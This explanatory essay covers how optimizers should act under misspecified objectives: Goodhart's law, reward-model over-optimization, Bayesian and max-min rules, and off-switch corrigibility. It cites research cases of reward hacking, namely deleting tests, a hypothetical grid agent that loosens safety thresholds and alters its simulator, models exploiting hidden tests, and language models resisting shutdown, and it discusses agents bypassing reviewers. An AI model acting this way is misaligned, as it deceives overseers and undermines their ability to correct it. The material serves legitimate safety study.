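# How an optimizer should act when it knows its objective is misspecified

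## Optimizing a goal that is known to be wrong

An optimizer scores the actions open to it and takes the one with the highest score. Many AI agents work this way, at least in part. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. An engineer may write the reward by hand, for instance as a count of the software tests that pass. Or a second neural network, called a reward model, computes it after learning from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Either way, the reward only approximates what the designers want, and they usually know that.

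Such an approximate score is a *proxy*. The *true objective* is what the designers or users actually want, and the agent never observes it in full. *Misspecification* means that the proxy differs from the true objective, or that the agent works from a list of candidate objectives that omits the true one. Even when an agent knows about the misspecification, the proxy is still its best evidence about what people want, so ignoring it would waste nearly everything the designers conveyed. But maximizing the proxy means relying on it in situations where nobody has checked it. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed decision rules between these extremes, and these rules differ in what they assume about the error.

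Writing a better proxy helps but rarely solves the whole problem. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and other hard-to-measure factors. It also cites an earlier result by Joar Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe from exploitation only if it equals the true objective up to scaling. It therefore helps to have a fallback, such as a *base policy*, a reference way of acting that is usually imitated from people or taken from a model before optimization. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy until performance on the true objective falls below the base policy's.

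### Four plans for a failing test suite

Suppose a coding agent must make a set of failing software tests pass. It can choose plan A, B or C, which are genuine fixes of increasing quality, or plan D, which deletes the tests. The proxy rewards getting a clean test report with little effort, and deleting the tests takes the least effort. The base policy is a model that imitates human programmers, who occasionally delete a test.

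| Plan | Base frequency | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest fix | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B, honest fix | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C, honest fix | 0.19 | 3 | 3 |
| D, delete the tests | 0.01 | 10 | 10, 0 or −50 |

The proxy is exactly right about A, B and C, but it may be wrong about D. If the tests were obsolete and the team wanted them gone, D is worth the full 10. If a reviewer restores them and nothing comes of it, D is worth 0. If nobody notices and a serious fault reaches the customers, D is worth −50.

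Under the proxy, the base policy's average reward is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.77. If D is really worth −50, its term becomes −0.50 and the true average is 1.17. An agent that maximizes the proxy picks D every time, so its proxy reward is 10 but its true reward in the bad case is −50. Always choosing C would earn 3 whatever D is worth, but the proxy scores give the agent no reason to choose C over D.

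*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a larger version of the same problem, in which a hypothetical coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

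### Noise, doubt and missing objectives

A proxy can be wrong in ways that call for quite different responses.

The mildest misspecification is random noise in the reward. Reward models learn from human comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes that feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. In the usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, an annotator prefers an answer with true reward r₁ to one with true reward r₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). The better answer wins about 73 percent of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1, and about 95 percent when they differ by 3. More comparisons average out this noise but do less to resolve subjective disagreement. If half the annotators want short answers and half want thorough ones, extra data yields a precise estimate of a compromise that may suit neither group.

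That is closer to uncertainty among listed objectives, where the agent has several candidates for the true objective and does not know which is correct. In the coding example, the three candidates give the same values to the honest fixes but value D at 10, 0 and −50. The agent can assign probabilities to the candidates, guard against the worst of them, or ask someone.

The hardest case is when the true objective is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. Suppose the tests guard a payment system and deleting them is worth −500. Evidence can shift an agent's probability only among the hypotheses it holds, so an agent with the three-entry list may become very confident and still be wrong. The designers can't easily complete the list either. Marklund and colleagues argue that any particular failure can usually be patched once found, but the space of failures is too large to exclude in advance.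 They support this with a theorem about an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy. For such an agent to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry a number of bits about the true reward that grows as 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. In a rich environment p is tiny, so the proxy needs a great deal of information. For a coding agent, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a safe proxy would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes.

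The theorem makes a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper's extension assumes that values generalize perfectly within clusters of outcomes and not at all between them. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the figure in terabytes should not be taken literally. The direction of the effect still holds. Skilled pursuit of the wrong score causes harm, while random or simple behavior under the same conditions is safe, because doing great harm on a power grid takes competence.

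### Why optimization selects for error

This effect is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, when he said of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, and notes that attempts to formalize it mathematically are recent.

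The simplest mechanism is the winner's curse, familiar from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. An option can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because the ranking flatters it. The harder an agent searches for a top score, the more of both it finds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, the expected true reward of an option with proxy score x is

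m + (x − m) · V / (V + N),

where m is the average true reward, V its variance and N the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The agent ends up disappointed, but it never does worse by choosing a higher score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and considers it the easiest form to beat: discount the scores by Bayes' rule and carry on. Some errors need no correction at all. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, a proxy that overstates every option by the same constant still ranks them perfectly.

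El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimization lowers true reward depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The danger comes from long-tailed gaps, where rare options have enormous errors. Plan D is such an option. If it is worth −50, its proxy score is off by 60, but the base policy chooses it so rarely that the policy's average score is off by only 0.60. The taxonomy calls this extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the agent out of the range where the proxy tracks the goal.

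Best-of-n sampling makes the process visible. The agent draws n plans from the base policy and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. D wins whenever it appears among the draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1 percent for a single draw, 10 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. The resulting averages are:

| Draws | Proxy reward | Truth if D = 10 | Truth if D = 0 | Truth if D = −50 |
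|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 2.60 | −2.18 |
| 100 | 7.44 | 7.44 | 1.10 | −30.60 |

The proxy column is the same in all three worlds and rises throughout. If D is worth 0, true reward improves at first, because the extra draws mostly replace A with C. It peaks at ten draws and then falls below its starting value. If D is worth −50, true reward never improves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction only or changes direction exactly once. That leaves four possible curves: steady gain, gain followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by gain. The paper calls the peak of the second curve the hacking threshold. An agent that could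 locate this threshold would know when to stop, but locating it requires some access to the true objective.

### How far a policy has moved

Many of the proposed rules limit the agent's distance from the base policy. The basic quantity for measuring this distance is the *density ratio*, π(a)/π₀(a), which is how many times as often the new policy π takes action a as the base policy π₀ does. The base policy deletes the tests (plan D) with probability 0.01, so an agent that always deletes them has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100 on that plan. Each action's contribution to the proxy's average error is multiplied by the same ratio, so D's contribution grows from 0.60 to 60.

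Two summaries of the ratios recur in the literature. The *KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is the expected logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ).

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/π₀(a) ) − 1.

KL and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the policies are identical, but they differ in how they treat an action that the base policy almost never takes. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability of taking the action and the base policy's, so going from a ratio of 10 to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. Chi-squared grows with the ratio itself, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues favor it.

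| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | χ² | Truth if D = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 5.3 | 1.66 | 4.26 | 3.00 |
| D in 10% of cases, the rest in base proportions | 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 | −3.48 |
| Always D | 100 | 4.61 | 99 | −50.00 |

Always deleting the tests is about 2.8 times as far from the base policy as always choosing C when measured by KL, and 23 times as far when measured by chi-squared. But a policy close to the base policy can still be dangerous. The policy in the middle row is the closest of the three by both measures, and it is far worse than always choosing C. Wahi makes the same point in general terms, noting that a large move can lead to a region where the proxy is accurate, while a small one can concentrate on a nearby exploit.

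For agents that act over many steps, the frequencies of single actions are not enough. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E( Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps t, and the indicator 1{…} counts the steps at which the policy is in that state and takes that action. Average reward is then the sum, over all states and actions, of μ(s, a) times the reward for that state and action. In a one-step problem like the coding example, the occupancy measure reduces to the action frequencies. Over many steps, the two can differ greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy that emphasized the cost of the insulin. At any single moment the policy behaved much like the base policy, tending to give only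 slightly smaller doses, but over time those doses took glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Researchers had long observed that true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized, but this was hard to measure when every data point needed human judges. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is gone at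 twice that distance. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal noise could not have produced it.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data, when GPT-4 judges quality. Outside language models, the fall can be steep. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, unrestrained optimization of the proxy ended with a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In a traffic simulator that rewarded average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway flowing freely,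 and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

More data moves the peak, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. In their theoretical model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

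where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of pM, the data cannot support further optimization. The measured peaks fit the square root of log M closely, and the pattern persisted when noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, as the experiment did, increases the square root of its logarithm by only 40 percent.

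Optimizing a misspecified reward can start to reduce real quality early in training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A weak grader supplied the reward, while a stronger model, acting as the expert, judged real quality. Over-optimization began within a few hundred steps, though the exact point varied considerably between runs. Even at the best checkpoint before the decline, the two models had achieved only 8 and 39 percent of the improvement from training on the expert's own grades.

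*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that got worse almost from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The early test had only 84 questions, so that drop amounts to 14 answers, but the decline was clear in the final comparison on 320 questions, where training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 4. The answers also grew longer and filled up with citations and legal jargon.

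A grader that does better on a fixed test set may not do better when a policy is trained against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which reward models that reason before grading beat simpler graders in validation, but their advantage shrank or often reversed once a policy optimized against them.

A capable model might deliberately look for the proxy's errors, whereas all these experiments treat them as something that optimization runs into. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer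 honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In a separate test on coding style, gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

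The result holds for the tasks tested, though the trend was stronger in some coding evaluations than in others. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than it had before fine-tuning, so the documents may also have made honesty more salient in general. Still, a model that tracks its grader this closely has reason to look for any gap between the grader and the true objective, even one the base policy would rarely reach. Højmark and colleagues also cite the evaluation organization METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not account for such active manipulation of the proxy because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it.

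## Averaging over possible objectives

The standard Bayesian approach is to list the candidate objectives, give each one a probability, and choose the option with the highest average value. In practice the candidates might be several reward models trained on the same human judgments. If the candidates are R₁ to Rₖ and their probabilities are p₁ to pₖ, the expected utility of an option a is

EU(a) = p₁·R₁(a) + p₂·R₂(a) + … + pₖ·Rₖ(a).

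Suppose the coding agent sees a 90 percent chance that the team wants the tests gone, in which case deleting them (plan D) is worth 10. It sees a 10 percent chance that deletion lets a serious fault through, in which case plan D is worth −50. Plan D's average score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Plan C, the best honest fix, scores 3 in both cases, so the agent deletes the tests.

It would do the same if it were certain that D was worth 4, because the average of the candidates is itself a reward function, and the agent maximizes it. This also holds for agents that act over many steps. Their average reward is a sum weighted by the occupancy measure, and averaging the candidates before or after taking that sum gives the same result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this well known, provided that the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward.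 Under that condition, uncertainty affects the agent's choice only by shifting the average, so it produces no caution by itself. If p is the probability that D is worth −50, D's average is 10 − 60p, which falls below 3 once p exceeds 7/60, or about 11.7 percent. The agent deletes the tests every time when p is below that threshold and never when p is above it.

Expected utility does not depend on how widely outcomes vary. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, yet nearly everyone would treat them differently. They argue that most people are somewhat risk averse, so an agent that acts for people needs a risk attitude as well as values and beliefs. A Bayesian can answer that the −50 is wrong unless it already includes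 how much the team dreads a serious fault. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that one can build risk aversion into the utilities this way, but they prefer to model it separately.

Averaging also needs a common scale. Doubling every value in a reward function leaves the preferences it expresses unchanged, but doubles its weight in the average. If the pessimistic hypothesis's values were doubled, to 6 for C and −100 for D, C would average 3.3 and D −1, and the agent would switch to C. The example avoids this problem because all the candidates give the same values to A, B and C, which fixes the scale. When the candidates have no values in common, probabilities alone do not determine a choice.

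### The optimizer's curse

An agent usually has only estimates of these averages, so the winner's curse applies to them too. In decision analysis this is called the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest case, in which three alternatives are all truly worth 0 and each estimate contains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for that effect because of a simulation error, but the new figures showed the same pattern.

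Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. With normal noise, this is the same discount as for regressional Goodhart: each estimate's distance from the mean is multiplied by V/(V + N), the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. Suppose the three alternatives have true values that vary around 0 with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The highest raw estimate then averages 1.20. Shrinking halves it to 0.60, which is also the average true value of the chosen alternative. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears, because the corrected value already accounts for everything the choice depended on. When the mean and variance of the true values are unknown, a hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates them from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's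 paper and a similar one published a year later both used this approach.

Shrinking the estimates does not change the choice if they are all equally noisy and share one prior, because they keep their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for a randomized experiment depends on the decision-maker's aim. A decision-maker needs to correct for selection to forecast the winner's effect, but can do well with the raw estimates if the only aim is to minimize regret, the loss from missing the best option.

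Shrinkage can change the ranking of options when some estimates are noisier than others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each of Meta's product experiments its own shrinkage factor and reports less bias than with existing methods. In the coding example, suppose true plan values have mean 2 and variance 4, and C's score of 3 is exact. If the noise in D's score of 10 has variance N, the score shrinks to 2 + 32/(4 + N), which is below 3 when the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 5.3. An agent that knew its scores for tampering were this noisy would choose C.

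However, this formula can only lower D's estimated value toward the mean of 2, so it can never produce an estimate of −50. To allow for an outcome that bad, the prior must explicitly include the possibility of disaster.

The curse also makes evaluation unreliable when the model used to choose a policy is also used to predict how well it will do. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a decade of *Management Science*, and all but two relied on this kind of model-based evaluation. They show that it can lead researchers to report large benefits that do not exist, even when all the usual justifications for it hold.

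### The given reward as evidence

The agent's probabilities in the example were assumed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives them from the proxy. It treats the proxy as evidence of what the designers want, written with a particular training environment in mind. Designers tend to write a proxy that produces good behavior in the situations they are thinking of, so it is weak evidence about what they want in situations they never considered.

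The method first assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many steps it spends on grass. A vector w holds the weights. For any proxy, the agent works out how it would behave in the training environment and records the average feature counts φ of that behavior. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designers write this proxy is proportional to exp(β · w·φ), where β measures how good they are at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

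P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w).

The normalizing term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designers could have written. This takes a lot of computation because each proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. The paper approximates Z(w) by sampling some of the proxies. Alternatively, it treats the agent as if it had watched β expert demonstrations of the proxy's behavior and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from observed behavior.

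Suppose the coding agent's designers choose between a proxy that scores D at 10 and one that scores it at −50, with β = 0.1. If the training projects allow deletion, the first proxy makes the agent delete tests and the second makes it choose C. If D is truly worth −50, the designers would choose the first proxy with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁰·³), or about 0.5 percent. If D is worth 10, that probability is 67 percent. An agent that starts with even odds and sees the first proxy should lower its probability that D is worth −50 to 0.7 percent. But if the test files were read-only during training, both proxies would have led to C, and the designers would have had no reason to prefer either. The odds then stay even, the expected value of D is −20, and the agent picks C.

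Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, which the designer had never considered. In one version, the robot could detect lava but had no reliable reward weight for it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. Two harder versions hid the terrain type behind 50-dimensional observations. A robot that optimized the proxy as written often drove into lava. Inverse reward design largely prevented this in the simple versions and when the proxy was a linear function of the raw observations. When the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, every method did worse.

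The posterior shows where the proxy is untrustworthy, but it would not by itself have kept the robot out of the lava. If the possible weights on lava are symmetric around zero, they average zero, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross lava whenever that route is shorter. The paper's appendix makes this point, so the experiments used a risk-averse planner, which picks the path with the best reward under the worst weights in a sample from the posterior.

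This planner also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The inference needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that Bayesian inference over the space of true rewards is feasible, but feasibility does not guarantee that the space contains the right one. Errors in other parts of the model matter too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an algorithm with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities cannot guarantee a reward that ranks policies exactly as the true one does, though small errors presumably do limited damage.

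### Why an uncertain agent may accept correction

An agent that is uncertain about its objective can gain by learning more before it acts. In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action whose value U only the human knows. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the robot's beliefs about U. This is at least as much as the robot expects from acting or shutting down, and it is more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

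For plan D, acting at once is worth 4. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 5 is the expected loss that a veto prevents. The human's decision is valuable information, so the robot has a reason to wait even if its objective places no value on the off switch itself.

The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 36 percent. If the agent sees only a 1 percent chance that D is disastrous, it will wait only for a reviewer who errs less than 4.8 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as erring less often when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They also point out that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example,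 a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants doesn't solve the problem either. In the simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of options.

Deference can fail even with a rational human who shares the agent's goals. Suppose the agent knows from logs that the tests are obsolete, but the reviewer does not. The reviewer would veto deleting them, so an agent that wants what the reviewer wants may do better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can have this effect, and that seemingly sensible measures against it sometimes make the problem worse. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*,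 adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences. The guarantee that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and expect to update by Bayes' rule, and agents built on other principles may turn such information down.

### When the list leaves out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent with a wrong model can fail to defer to the human. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, and the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The error occurs when θ is 1 in 5 percent of cases,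 and the result is then −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected value is negative.

A shutdown option does not help, because the faulty agent expects more from continuing than from shutting down. The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct given its evidence, and here they are not. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but only if the agent cannot avoid the situation in which it can receive such an order. Carey therefore recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

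He also examines a proposed safeguard, in which the agent obeys orders for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model predicted those orders badly. An agent whose model confuses two actions could pass this test perfectly and then perform the worse one forever.

Less drastic omissions make the agent defer less, but don't stop it from deferring altogether. Suppose the coding agent assigns a 1 percent chance to D being worth −50, when the real loss would be 500. It will still wait for a perfect reviewer, but it will bypass any reviewer who errs more than 4.8 percent of the time. With the correct figure, it would tolerate an error rate of up to 34 percent.

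### Incomplete preferences

Averaging gives every option a single number, so for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Philosophers call such preferences *complete*. Several researchers have argued that safe agents need incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. This differs from indifference because adding a small bonus to one option makes an indifferent agent prefer it, while an agent that hasn't ranked the two options may still have no preference.

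One argument comes from *The shutdown problem* (2024), in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. An agent that expects to do more good by running than by stopping has a reason to protect itself, which an agent with no preferences between futures of different lengths lacks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave without such preferences in grid worlds where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose almost evenly among the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

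Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. If a detour extends the game from two steps to five, an agent trained this way takes it about half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. He also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. The request is evidence of danger, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply.

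This reply repeats the off-switch argument, so it also depends on a sound model. The experiments that Thorstad discusses give it partial support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models math problems and warned them that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Nothing harmful was at stake, and the models are no longer recent.

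A second argument is that people's values are incomplete. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone with two values and no fixed exchange rate between them. A programmer might care about both finishing quickly and keeping thorough tests. If annotation software forces a choice, the programmer may answer differently on different days, and an agent that assumes a single utility function will mistake the conflict for error. If the agent is also certain of its estimate, it will never prefer to defer. Letting people say that two options are incomparable removes this problem, but the agent has no basis for acting where the options remain incomparable.

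Benavoli and colleagues keep Bayesian learning. They reply to critics that an agent can hold ordinary, precise probabilities over several utility functions at once, and so learn incomplete preferences by Bayes' rule. They ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, but agents that kept even a rough approximation of the posterior did. They concede that their guarantees fail if the agent and the human hold different beliefs about the world.

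For shutdown they go further and rank obedience above every other goal. Enough unfinished tasks can outweigh a finite bonus for obeying, and an infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good. So the agent compares options by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. This works for a clear instruction such as "shut down," but a ban on killing ranked the same way might forbid driving altogether, since every trip carries some risk of death.

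### A prior that contains the worry

Robust rules guard against bad cases without assigning them probabilities. The best Bayesian argument against these rules is that a good prior already accounts for the bad cases. Suppose the designers fear that deleting the tests could have a value of −500. They can add that hypothesis with probability q, taken from the optimistic one, and D's average becomes 4 − 510q. This falls below C's 3 once q exceeds 1/510, or about 0.2 percent, and an ordinary averaging agent then leaves the tests alone.

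If the suspicion is weaker than that, refusing D lowers the expected score. With the original probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, always choosing C loses an average of one point per decision. An agent that refuses D anyway is acting as if disaster were more likely than its designers believe. Clatterbuck and colleagues list two traditional defenses of expected utility: it follows from plausible axioms of rational choice, and it gives better results in the long run. The first defense does not depend on repeated decisions, but the second does, and it is weaker here because an agent that is wrong about what its team wants is wrong in every decision.

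Critics can reply that the choice depends on whether q is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, which nobody knows, and that a training set without deletions provides no evidence either way. But a rule that protects against the worst objective on a list has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether −500 belongs on the list. If it does, −5,000 or −50,000 might too, and the designers cannot decide where to stop without judging how likely these losses are.

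## Max-min expected utility over objectives

An averaging agent needs a probability for every objective, and its designers may have no basis for choosing those probabilities. Max-min expected utility lets them specify a set of probability distributions instead. For each option, the agent calculates the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest value. It then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Economists developed this rule to explain how people bet when they don't know the odds.

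### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes bets on which many reasonable people neither follow expected utility theory nor wish to. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses a version with two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown ratio. A player names an urn and a color and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that color. People tend not to care which color they name, but for either color they prefer urn A. No probabilities fit these choices, because preferring A for black implies that black has less than a 50 percent chance in urn B, and preferring A for red implies the same about red, yet the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

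In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the player has too little information to settle on one probability, so she considers a range and judges each bet by its worst case. Suppose she thinks the share of black balls in urn B lies between 40 and 60 percent. If dollars measure utility, a bet on either color from urn B is worth $40 at worst, and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

Expected utility theory excludes this behavior through its *independence* axiom. If you prefer option f to option g, you must also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where h pays the same in every state, and call the weaker version *certainty-independence*. They then add *uncertainty aversion*, which requires someone who is indifferent between f and g to like a mixture of the two at least as much as either one. If the player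 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, she wins with a probability of exactly 50 percent whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $40, because the two bets hedge each other. An option that pays the same in every state cannot hedge anything, so independence still holds when h is such an option.

The other axioms are more familiar. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when some utility function u and some closed, convex set 𝒫 of probability distributions rank every option f by

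V(f) = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ u(f) ].

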